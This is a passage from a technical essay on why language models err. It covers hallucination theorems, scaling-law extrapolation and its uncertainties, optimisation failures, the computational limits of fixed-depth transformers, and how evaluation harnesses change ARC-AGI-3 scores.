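Xu and colleagues' argument about computing time is more practical. Over a billion 30-letter strings use only a and b, and each extra letter in the string doubles the number. A model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the length can't list them all once the strings are long enough, and adding layers or training data doesn't change this.

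Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough correct training data can make the probability of a wrong answer as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is. They still accept the general argument that every model may fail on infinitely many questions, and even prove a stronger version in which a single truth makes every computable model do so.

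Both theorems hold because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth gets infinitely many questions wrong, but users see a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. Long questions are rare, and a large enough sample will contain nearly all the short ones users ask. With an alphabet of 27 characters and 1% of questions longer than 20 characters, their formula requires about 8 × 10³³ examples to keep the error rate below 3%. They don't suggest real models need this much, because real language has patterns their theorem ignores.

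All the program's errors are blanks, since its training answers are correct. If a blank counted as "I don't know", the program would never state a falsehood, even after training on a single example. It needs the huge sample only to answer enough questions to be useful.

The theorem also requires that users' questions come from the same fixed distribution as the training data, so Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies if new facts keep arriving. This requirement is like assuming a fixed stock of facts, in which case Kalai and Vempala's bound also tends to zero. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training data match the real world, although Suzuki and colleagues set their bound aside as a result about training data that differ from it.

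Suzuki and colleagues conclude that any practical problem with falsehoods must come from the data or the algorithm. This overlooks missing context, because their definition assumes that the text of a question alone determines which answers are acceptable. A user who asks about "phones" may mean landlines, and neither more data nor a better algorithm can reliably prevent a model from mistakenly replying about mobiles.

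In the table, "more data" means more data of the same kind, and "different grading" means grading that penalizes wrong answers but not "I don't know". Such grading can at best replace a false answer with "I don't know", and only if the model can detect its own uncertainty.

| Cause | More data | Larger model class | Different interface | Different grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts, fixed stock | yes, eventually | no | yes, if a search finds the fact | yes, by abstaining |
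| Rare facts, new ones keep arriving | not necessarily | no | yes, if a search finds the fact | yes, by abstaining |
| Model can't express the rule | no | yes | sometimes, for example with a calculator | partly |
| Computation too hard | no | only if it allows enough computing time | only if a tool can do the computation | yes, by abstaining |
| Questions unlike the training data | no, needs data of a different kind | not reliably | sometimes | partly, as the model may be confidently wrong |
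| Errors in the training data | no | no | yes, with a reliable source | partly, as the model may be confidently wrong |
| Missing context | no | no | yes, if the model can ask | yes, by abstaining |
| Grading that rewards guessing | only by leaving fewer questions to guess | only by leaving fewer questions to guess | partly, through instructions in the prompt | yes |

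## Estimating the unlimited-data error from finite experiments

A developer choosing among these remedies has to estimate how much of a real model's error would remain with unlimited data. A held-out test set measures the risk of a trained model, but it doesn't show what the same training would achieve with more data or how good the best model in the class is. Researchers therefore simulate an endless supply of data on a small problem, extrapolate from a series of training runs, or build a task whose best possible answer they can calculate. With any of these methods, they can mistake optimisation error for an error floor.

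### Fresh data at every step

Image classifiers usually train on the same sample many times over. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared this with training in which every example is new. They called ordinary training the Real World and the endless supply the Ideal World, and gave both the same architecture, settings and number of steps. The test error then splits into:

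Real World error = Ideal World error + (Real World error − Ideal World error)

The bracketed term is called the *bootstrap error*, and is roughly the estimation error of a training run of fixed length. The Ideal World error contains everything else, including any optimisation error.

A network that trains for 100 passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures, processes 5 million images. The Ideal World version needs 5 million different images, which don't exist. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore created CIFAR-5m, a set of 6 million similar pictures made with an image generator and labelled by a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. They also used 155,000 real photographs of hunting dogs and birds. The Real World networks made 120 passes over 10,000 of these photographs, and the Ideal World networks made fewer than eight passes over the whole set, with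 random crops and flips to make each pass different.

The two errors were close at the end of training in both tests. For 500 randomly chosen architectures on CIFAR-5m, they were often within 3% of each other, although the Ideal World networks had trained on 100 times as many different images.

This finding is about *soft error*, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose 80% of pictures of a certain kind are labelled "cat" and 20% "dog". A network trained on endless data learns to answer "cat" every time and is wrong 20% of the time. A network that has memorised its sample tends to answer "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%, so it is wrong 32% of the time. The soft error is 32% for both, because the first network gives the labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Measuring log-loss instead made even more difference. The two worlds diverged drastically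 on it because the Real World networks became overconfident. An analyst who looked only at log-loss would have concluded that these networks badly needed more data.

A small bootstrap error doesn't mean that more data would be useless. Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training in both worlds when the Real World network's training error fell below 1%, because after that the Real World network barely changes while the Ideal World network keeps improving. A larger sample takes longer to fit, so this rule allows more training. Suppose that a network fits 10,000 images after 5,000 steps, when the test error is 20% in both worlds, and fits 50,000 images after 30,000 steps, when the test error is 10% in both. The bootstrap error is zero each time, but five times the data has halved the test error. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this longer training was the main benefit of a larger sample.

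The bootstrap error was larger with small samples and without random crops and flips. It was also large in a linear regression with 1,000 input variables and 20 examples, where the model class contained the true rule and nearly all the error came from the small sample.

A network trained on 50,000 of CIFAR-5m's generated pictures had an error of 11% on real CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 5% for the same architecture trained on real ones. The error reached with unlimited generated pictures may therefore differ from the error reached with unlimited photographs.

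Later work supports a limited version of the claim. Nikhil Ghosh, Song Mei and Bin Yu (2021) proved in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* that, in a simpler kind of learning, the two worlds stay close for one stage of training, even though training error is already much lower than test error. For language models, Niklas Muennighoff, Alexander Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as new text. With more repetition, the value of further training eventually fell to zero.

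### Extrapolating a scaling law

Nobody can supply a large language model with a hundred times more text to see what happens. Developers instead train many smaller models and fit a curve to their losses. The usual curve is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the log-loss per token in nats, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The last term vanishes as D grows without limit, so it estimates the loss caused by limited data. The middle term estimates the loss caused by limited model size, and E is the loss that remains when both data and model size are unlimited.

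Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this curve to more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They then trained the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their constants for the data term are B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Since 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,517, limited data accounts for 410.7/2,517, or 0.163 nats, of Chinchilla's loss.

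Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, recovered the data points from one of the original paper's charts and fitted the curve again. Their constants give a different answer:

| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
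| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with unlimited data | 1.77 | 1.90 |

The two fits give nearly the same loss for the model that DeepMind trained, but their estimates for the same model with unlimited data differ by about 0.12 nats. Limited data accounts for two thirds of the loss above E in the 2022 fit and slightly less than half in the refit. A developer deciding whether to collect ten times more text would expect the loss to fall by 0.08 nats based on the 2022 fit and 0.04 based on the refit.

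The refit is more credible because Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the 2022 constants fit the recovered data poorly, and the original team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The 2022 curve therefore contained an optimisation error. Rounding also affects the estimate. An exponent of 0.284 would be printed as 0.28, but using 0.284 lowers the data term from 0.163 to 0.146.

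### What the constant E measures

A small error in the measured losses causes a larger error in E. Suppose three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 2.40, 2.20 and 2.10. The second improvement is half the first, so if the pattern continues, the remaining improvements add up to 0.10 and E is 2.00. If the largest model's loss were 2.11 instead, the second improvement would be 45% of the first and E would be about 2.04, so an error of 0.01 in one measurement would change E by nearly four times as much.

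Some researchers read the constant as the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody can check this by measuring the entropy directly. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) gives the example of 1,024 samples, each 1,024 tokens long. Almost every sample differs from the others, so the simplest estimate of the entropy is about the logarithm of 1,024, however many other texts the source can produce. Reliable estimates require assumptions about the structure of the text.

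*A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) proposes fitting a power law plus a constant to the losses of larger and larger models, and using the constant as the entropy. This assumes that the gap between model and text disappears as models grow. If every model in the series trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the constant would also include the data term. With the 2022 constants, it would be 1.85 instead of 1.69. If every model could read only the previous 2,000 tokens, the constant would also include the loss from missing earlier text, which is an interface term.

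Interpreting the fitted constant as entropy also assumes that training finds the model that best fits the sample. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) cautions that gradient training may stop at a model that fits less well. If this happens at every model size, the fitted constant will also include the resulting optimisation error.

The curve may also change shape outside the range of the experiments. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the scaling law predicts, and suggests that only one component of the loss follows a power law. If so, a curve fitted to small models will predict too low a loss for large ones.

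A fitted limit also depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues fixed the data at 200 million tokens and estimated how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. They fitted a power law to the losses of models of increasing size and used its constant term as the estimate. Stronger *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, allowed larger models to keep improving instead of overfitting. Averaging the forecasts of several separately trained models lowered the constant further. Their best combination matched a baseline trained on about five times as much data. An analyst who had seen only the baseline's limit might have blamed all the remaining error on a lack of data, even though a better training method could remove some of it.

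### A sum or a maximum

Adding the two error terms is itself an assumption. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a law that uses only the larger one:

L(N, D) = H + max(A/N^α, B/D^β)

H is the entropy of the output given the input. The law treats what a model has to learn as a list of patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The amount of data determines how far down the list the model can learn, and the model's size determines how many patterns it can represent. If there is enough data to learn 1,000 patterns but the model has room for only 250, it learns 250, and more data makes no difference.

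The exponents follow from how quickly the patterns weaken down the list. Suppose the variance of pattern k falls as k^(−ν) and its contribution to the prediction as k^(−μ). A model that has learned the first K patterns has an error proportional to K^(−(μ − 1)), so if μ is 1.5, learning four times as many patterns halves the error. An earlier version, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), gives the steps. The number of patterns a model can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/ν), so β is (μ − 1)/ν. Weaker patterns take up more of a model's capacity, so α is (μ − 1)/(d(ν + 1)), where d depends on the architecture.

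For the 70-billion-parameter model, the choice between a sum and a maximum matters as much as the choice of constants. With the 2022 constants, unlimited data would reduce the loss by 0.163 nats under the sum but by only 0.080 under the maximum, because the model term would take over. With the refitted constants, the gain is 0.075 under the sum and zero under the maximum, since the model term is already slightly larger. (These constants come from fitting the sum, so a proper comparison would fit the maximum separately.)

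Majumdar argues that the sum reappears when the two terms are balanced. This is true only if the constants change, because the sum of two equal terms is twice their maximum. For the same reason, an experimenter can't tell which law is right from runs that keep data and model size in balance, and would have to train some models with far too much data for their size and others with far too little.

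The existing exponents hardly test the theory. Majumdar says the refitted ratio α/β, about 0.95, is consistent with a d close to 1 and a moderately large ν. But if d is exactly 1, ν must be about 19, and the second pattern would have less than 1/500,000 of the variance of the first. If d is 0.8, ν is only about 3. The law is a plausible alternative to the sum, but its support so far comes from the derivation, not from a fit to training runs.

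### Can a test set measure the loss?

All these curves are based on losses measured on held-out text. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) prove that such measurements can't reliably rank models by their true log-loss, because a rare text can have an unlimited effect on the average.

Suppose two models are identical except on one document, which makes up a millionth of all documents. The first model gives it a reasonable probability, but the second gives it one so small that the log-loss is 10 billion nats. This adds 10,000 nats to the second model's average loss per document. A test set of 10,000 documents has a 99% chance of not containing this document, in which case the two models' average losses on the test set would be nearly equal.

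The proof requires a sample size that works for every possible distribution and every pair of models, including absurd ones like this. A developer can avoid the problem by spreading a small part of each forecast evenly over all tokens. If that part is one in a thousand and there are 100,000 tokens, no token has a probability below one in 100 million, so no token can add more than 18.4 nats to the loss. The change raises the average loss by at most 0.001 nats per token. If documents have limited length, the test average then converges to the true loss at a predictable rate.

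Aiyer and colleagues also show that other measures don't have this weakness. For example, a test set can reliably estimate how often a model's programs run correctly, because each result is either 0 or 1.

A few tokens with very high loss can dominate the mean. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) recommends also reporting the median token loss. The median describes typical tokens better, but it can't replace the mean in this analysis because log-loss splits into entropy and KL divergence only when it is averaged.

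Conversely, a wrong answer may barely affect the loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) studies models that copy long strings of bits. If a model copies 10,000 bits with almost complete confidence and gets one wrong, with a loss of 7 nats on that bit, the average loss is only about 0.0007 nats per bit, but the copy is wrong. The paper proves that, for a wide class of transformers, a model that copies some long string correctly and with high confidence must fail in this way on others. A loss close to its limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the error rate on a task is also close to its limit.

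### Tasks with a known best answer

On an artificial task, researchers can calculate the Bayes risk instead of extrapolating to it. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, built such a task from a programming language with five instructions. They listed all 86 million valid programs up to 13 instructions long and gave each a prior weight that halves with every added instruction.

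A language model sees some inputs and outputs of a hidden program and must predict the output for a new input. The ideal forecast comes from discarding every program that contradicts the examples and adding up the weights of the rest for each output. If the remaining programs that output 01 have a total weight of 1/32 and those that output 11 have 1/128, the ideal probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. In another task, the model predicts a program's output one symbol at a time, where each symbol is 0, 1 or an end marker.

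A plateau is easy to interpret when the lowest possible loss is known exactly. In a version with shorter programs, that minimum falls from 3.99 bits with no examples to about 0.01 bits with eight. A predictor that uses the frequencies of past outputs but ignores the inputs is still 2.2 bits above the minimum after twelve examples. By then the examples leave almost no uncertainty about the next output, so the excess loss must come from the predictor.

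Ozelim and Zenil tested language models in 105 set-ups, and the probabilities needed for comparison were available for 81 of them. They scored each of these on a scale where the ideal forecast gets 1 and a forecast that treats the three symbols as equally likely gets 0.5, and 78 scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right answer 86% of the time but scored 0.33. Across models, accuracy did not correlate significantly with this score. The ideal forecast was right 98% of the time after four examples, while the models averaged 62% after eight.

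These scores don't measure the models' error floor. The prompt specifies that one fixed program produced the outputs, but not the programming language or that shorter programs are more likely. A perfect reasoner with different expectations about the program would also score below 1. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that they still need to test models that are given the rules.

The choice of test items also made the models look worse. Ozelim and Zenil left out very short outputs, but the ideal forecast doesn't allow for this. When the ideal forecast gave at least a 50% chance that an output had ended, the output had ended only 20% of the time. The models' average estimate in those cases was 24%, which was closer to the actual rate than the ideal forecast. The end symbol accounts for 89% of the measured difference on this task. When Ozelim and Zenil compared only the predictions of 0 and 1, 69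 of 80 set-ups were still worse than the equal-probability forecast.

Answers that get worse as examples accumulate are better evidence of faulty reasoning. The examples contain no errors, so a new one can never rule out the true program or lower its probability, whatever the prior. Yet the models went from a correct answer to a wrong one 6,545 times, and from wrong to correct 13,702 times. The ideal forecast went from correct to wrong 46 times and from wrong to correct 406 times, and it never lost a correct answer after the remaining programs agreed. Different priors could explain some of the models' lost answers, but probably not so many.

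Estimating an unlimited-data error with this task would require training a model on more and more programs drawn from the same prior. The model could then learn the prior, and any remaining loss above the ideal would come from its model class or its training.

### When training misses a solution

Error that stops falling on unlimited fresh data can still be optimisation error. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with a much larger network. The larger network did much worse, even with fresh images at every training step. Approximation error can't explain the difference, because the larger network can compute every function the convolutional one can.

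*Parities* are a cleaner example. The input is a string of n random bits, and the label indicates whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. Each example gives an equation about the subset, so with 30 bits, about 40 examples almost always determine it. A small network can represent the rule. But each step of gradient training moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the average loss, and for parities this direction contains almost no information about the subset.

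Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah (2017) show why in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Write f(x) for the network's output, ∇f(x) for its gradient with respect to the weights, and h(x) for the true label, coded as +1 or −1. For squared loss, the average gradient is proportional to:

E[f(x)∇f(x)] − E[h(x)∇f(x)]

Here E is the average over inputs. Only the second term depends on the secret. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so ∇f can't correlate strongly with many of the 2ⁿ possible parities at once. Averaged over all secrets, the squared size of the second term is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² is the average squared size of ∇f(x).

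With 30 bits, the useful part of the gradient is typically no more than 1/32,768 of G. Detecting it above the random variation between examples would take about a billion fresh examples at every step. With 50 bits, the useful part would be smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In the experiments, networks learned parities of a few bits but did no better than chance on parities of 30 bits. The proof covers training on average gradients, and a method that solves the equations directly doesn't have this difficulty.

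When a parity depends on only a few bits of the input, training may appear to have failed while the network is still making progress. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues trained networks on parities of a few bits hidden in longer strings. The loss stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the weights had been moving towards the solution throughout. Someone who fitted a curve to the flat part would have estimated the unlimited-data error to be at chance.

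Language models can fail in a similar way on a problem that looks much easier. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used star-shaped graphs, with several arms leading out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and the endpoint of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to that endpoint. The only real decision is which arm to take first.

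During training, the model predicts each point on the path from the correct earlier points. After the first step, it can find the next point by looking up which connection leads onward from the last one, without considering the destination. It learns this shortcut quickly, and the later points then stop training it to plan. The first step is too hard to learn from its own examples alone. When the trained model writes the whole path, it picks an arm at random, so with five arms it is right 20% of the time. On a path of five steps, its loss is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, on the first step and almost zero on the others, which averages 0.32 nats per step.

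The lowest possible loss on this task is zero, and a model can reach it only by choosing the right arm. The training objective therefore favours the correct solution, but training doesn't find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan used finite training sets, so their experiments don't prove that the failure would persist with unlimited data. However, the shortcut would work just as well on new graphs.

Changing the training removes the failure. If the model is trained to write the path backwards from the destination, each step is a simple lookup and the model learns the task. Training it to predict the whole path without seeing the correct earlier points also worked in some cases. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Arvid Frydenlund (2025) found several other changes that let the same kind of model succeed.

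Changing the training method is also the best way to diagnose a plateau. If the same architecture reaches a lower loss with another training method, as free embeddings did with a different loss function, the difference was optimisation error. On an artificial task, a researcher can set the weights to a known solution by hand and check that the loss is lower. If every attempt fails, a better solution may still exist, and only a proof about the model class or the input can rule that out.

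## When the model, the data and the tools change together

In the argument from failure, the sample grows while the distribution, the loss, the model class and the interface stay fixed. Developers of language models rarely keep all of these fixed. Between releases, they may add parameters and training text, let the model write longer intermediate steps, and connect it to new tools, so a limit that held for one release may not hold for the next.

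### Which goes to infinity first

If a model grows along with its data, approximation error and estimation error both shrink, and the remaining error can depend on whether the model or the data grows faster.

Suppose a learner for the x² problem divides the range from −1 to 1 into P equal bins. For each new x it predicts the average y of the training examples in the same bin, or zero if the bin is empty. To keep the formula short, let y equal x² exactly, without noise. With N examples and many bins, the squared error is roughly:

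error ≈ 4/(9P²) + 0.2 e^(−N/P)

The first term is the approximation error from treating x² as flat within each bin. The second is the share of bins that are empty, e^(−N/P), times 0.2, the average squared error of predicting zero. (The formula leaves out the sampling error inside filled bins, which is never larger than the first term.)

If N goes to infinity first, every bin fills up and the error is 4/(9P²), which then tends to zero as P grows. If P goes to infinity first, every new case falls into an empty bin and the error is 0.2, however large N then becomes. If N and P grow in proportion, the error tends to a value between 0 and 0.2, which is 0.074 with one example per bin and 0.010 with three.

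A developer who doubled the number of bins whenever the data doubled could see the error level off at 0.074 and mistake that level for an error floor. Doubling the data without adding bins would cut the error to 0.027.

The order can't matter if adding data or parameters never raises the error, because the error then approaches the same lowest value in any order. The bin learner doesn't meet this condition, since extra bins eventually raise its error when N is fixed. Large networks can also fail to meet it, as in the experiments where bigger models overfitted 200 million tokens until the researchers strengthened the weight decay.

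A network can grow in width, the number of units in each layer, or in depth, the number of layers. As a network gets wider, engineers have to shrink its initial weights to keep the signals stable, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how the rate of shrinking determines which limit the network approaches. If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the network's internal features hardly change from their random starting values, whereas shrinking them in proportion to 1/width lets the features adapt to the data. Calculations based on the first limit often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

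Researchers have shown that, in some cases, width and depth can go to infinity in either order with the same result. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (Hayou, 2023) studies networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. If each correction is scaled by 1/√depth, the correlations between the untrained network's responses to different inputs tend to the same values in either order. Earlier work suggested that the order does matter in certain other networks. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) extends Hayou's result to network outputs after any fixed number of training steps, but only for linear networks. Both results hold the amount of data fixed.

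### A limit theory of foundation models

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, write performance as a function of the amount of data N, the model size P and the number of training steps K. (*Foundation models* are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.) They assume that the joint limit equals the limit from sending K to infinity first, then P, then N, and argue that this is reasonable because the error never rises as N or P grows. This may be true of well-tuned systems, but it isn't true of the bin learner, for which sending P to infinity before N gives the bad limit of 0.2.

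In their theory the width is fixed and the depth grows, so the infinite model is an endless stack of blocks of layers. The main condition concerns each block's *Lip number*, the long-run factor by which repeating the block can stretch the distance between two inputs. A block that multiplies its input by 1.01 has a Lip number of 1.01, and a thousand copies of it multiply the input by about 21,000. Under some technical assumptions, the stack converges if two conditions hold:

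1. From some layer on, no block has a Lip number above 1.
2. The blocks approach a common block fast enough for their differences from it to have a finite sum.

Shu and colleagues state that these conditions are also necessary, but the second isn't. If the blocks alternately halve and quarter their input, the output tends to zero, so the limit exists even though the blocks don't converge to a single block. Another theorem in the same paper covers this case.

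A larger difficulty is that the paper defines "emergent intelligence" as the existence of the limit, so a network that outputs zero for every input meets the definition. Infinite-data analysis needs the value of the limit, and Shu and colleagues leave finding that value for models in general to future work.

They do bound how fast a finite system approaches its limit. Leaving out constants, the difference is at most:

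N^(−1/2) + P^(−1/2) + β^K

Here β is a number below 1 that is smaller when the loss is easier to minimise. The proof assumes that the loss has a single valley, which is rarely true of deep networks. β may also depend on N and P. For one type of network, Shu and colleagues cite a result in which β approaches 1 so quickly that K would have to grow faster than N² times an exponential function of P. Sending K to infinity first hides how fast it would have to grow.

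Their experiments compare two arrangements of layers. GPT-2 normalises the signal before each main operation in a block, and its blocks can meet the condition on Lip numbers. GPT-1 normalises afterwards, and its blocks violate the condition. With a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens each, the GPT-2 arrangement averaged 47.6% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 34.9% for the GPT-1 arrangement. In a separate test with 6 to 96 layers, training was stable only for the GPT-2 arrangement. The Lip number may be a useful guide to stable training, but we can't tell from runs of this size what error would remain with unlimited data.

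### Computation at answer time

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. This limits what it can compute if it has to answer immediately.

One example is a shell game with five cups in a row and a ball under one of them. The prompt gives the ball's starting position and a list of n swaps, and the model must output the ball's final position.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer of fixed depth that answers at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, if each number inside the model has a precision proportional to the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that count their inputs, if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that the five-cup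 problem is as hard as any in a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰. Most specialists think NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can answer the five-cup question at once for lists of every length, whatever its training data.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes that precision stays constant as inputs grow. This restricts the model to the smaller class AC⁰, whose gates can't count, and the limit no longer depends on an unproved conjecture. If each move either swaps cups 1 and 2 or does nothing, the ball's final position depends on whether the number of swaps is odd, which AC⁰ circuits can't compute for long lists of moves.

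Both limits disappear if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. If the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2 with 4, 1 with 4, and 3 with 5, the model writes 4, 1, 1. Each step needs only the last position and the next swap, so a model with few layers can track the ball through any number of swaps.

How much the written steps add depends on their number. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal kept the logarithmic precision and slightly changed how the model normalises its signals. They found that:

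- A logarithmic number of steps adds only a little to what the model can compute.
- A number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for every problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve. The five-cup problem is one of these, because the machine only has to remember which cup hides the ball.
- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows in the same way.

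Li and colleagues proved that with constant precision, T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit of T gates. Their model may use different weights for each input length, and its internal vectors grow slowly with that length. They also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects, with fresh examples at every training step. Shallow models did far better when they wrote out the intermediate results. Examples were effectively unlimited with or without the written steps, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference.

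These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They also concern lists that grow without limit. For any single length, a deep enough model can answer at once by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, which reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. But if the depth is fixed and the list grows, the model eventually fails (assuming NC¹ is larger than TC⁰), so the order of limits matters here as well.

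*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a criterion based on margins for such cases. Suppose the limiting model would get 95% of a certain kind of question right and the user needs 80%, so the margin is 15 points. A finite model is good enough if its errors from optimisation, limited size and limited sample add up to less than 15 points. The user needs estimates of these errors for that kind of question, since an average over short and long lists could hide a failure on the long ones.

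### The same model on two harnesses

Writing out intermediate steps enlarges the set of functions a system can express. Tools, retrieval and memory also change its interface. For example, a document added to a search index after training can correct an answer without being a training example, because retrieval may place it in the model's input.

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. It turns the state of the task into a prompt, carries out the model's actions, and controls how much of the past the model sees at the next step. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much a harness can matter. The player sees grids of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

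In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for Astra on two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations instead of leaving the model to manage them. The table gives Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, at each setting for how much the model reasons.

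| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in the cases that both harnesses solved.

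Astra was the same model in both columns, so its scores on the Standard harness underestimate what it could already do after training. An analyst who had seen only the 62.7% might have attributed errors to the model's size or training data, even though those errors disappeared when Astra could keep its earlier reasoning.

An earlier experiment suggests how this happens. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time hindered GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in two ways. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

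Dropping old messages can destroy information about the game. The model's private reasoning came from what it had already seen, so by the data-processing inequality the reasoning held no extra information about the game, but discarding it forced the model to redo that work at every turn. OpenAI published only the combined gain, so we don't know how much came from fixing each problem.

The Standard harness doesn't necessarily set an error floor at 37.3%. ARC Prize states that the harness provides all the information needed to solve each game. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to write complete notes might do much better. Practice under the test's conditions could help even if more data of the same kind doesn't.

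### When the harness supplies part of the answer

A higher score on a new harness can also come partly from the harness itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) demonstrates the extreme case by releasing a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions, with no contribution from the model.

A harness can also help a model in ways that are hard to detect. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that a harness can present a game as raw images, grids of symbols, lists of objects, or changes since the last frame. A list of objects leaves the model with less of the image to interpret. For this reason, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a change in the description, the observations or the permitted actions as a new environment, even if the task is the same, and keeps all three fixed when comparing agents.

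The ARC-AGI-3 team also tested how well harnesses built by hand around three public games carry over to the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Opus 4.6 could evidently play the first game with a suitable strategy, but the two scores don't show how much of that strategy came from the harness.

The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because it wasn't built for these games and the reasoning it keeps is the model's own. But ARC Prize can't see the hidden reasoning, so it can't check exactly what passes from one turn to the next. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code, and it built programs such as a maze solver for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

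Comparisons between models are harder to interpret when the harness changes too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely reported comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score on that harness is 62.7%, still a large improvement. But the two models may differ in size, training data and training method, and comparing their scores on the same harness can't show which of these differences caused the improvement.

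A model can also score higher if it was trained on the test questions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games, but warns that the models were released after the games, which may have been in their training data. It therefore claims only that the agents have mastered the public set.

### A finite stock of text

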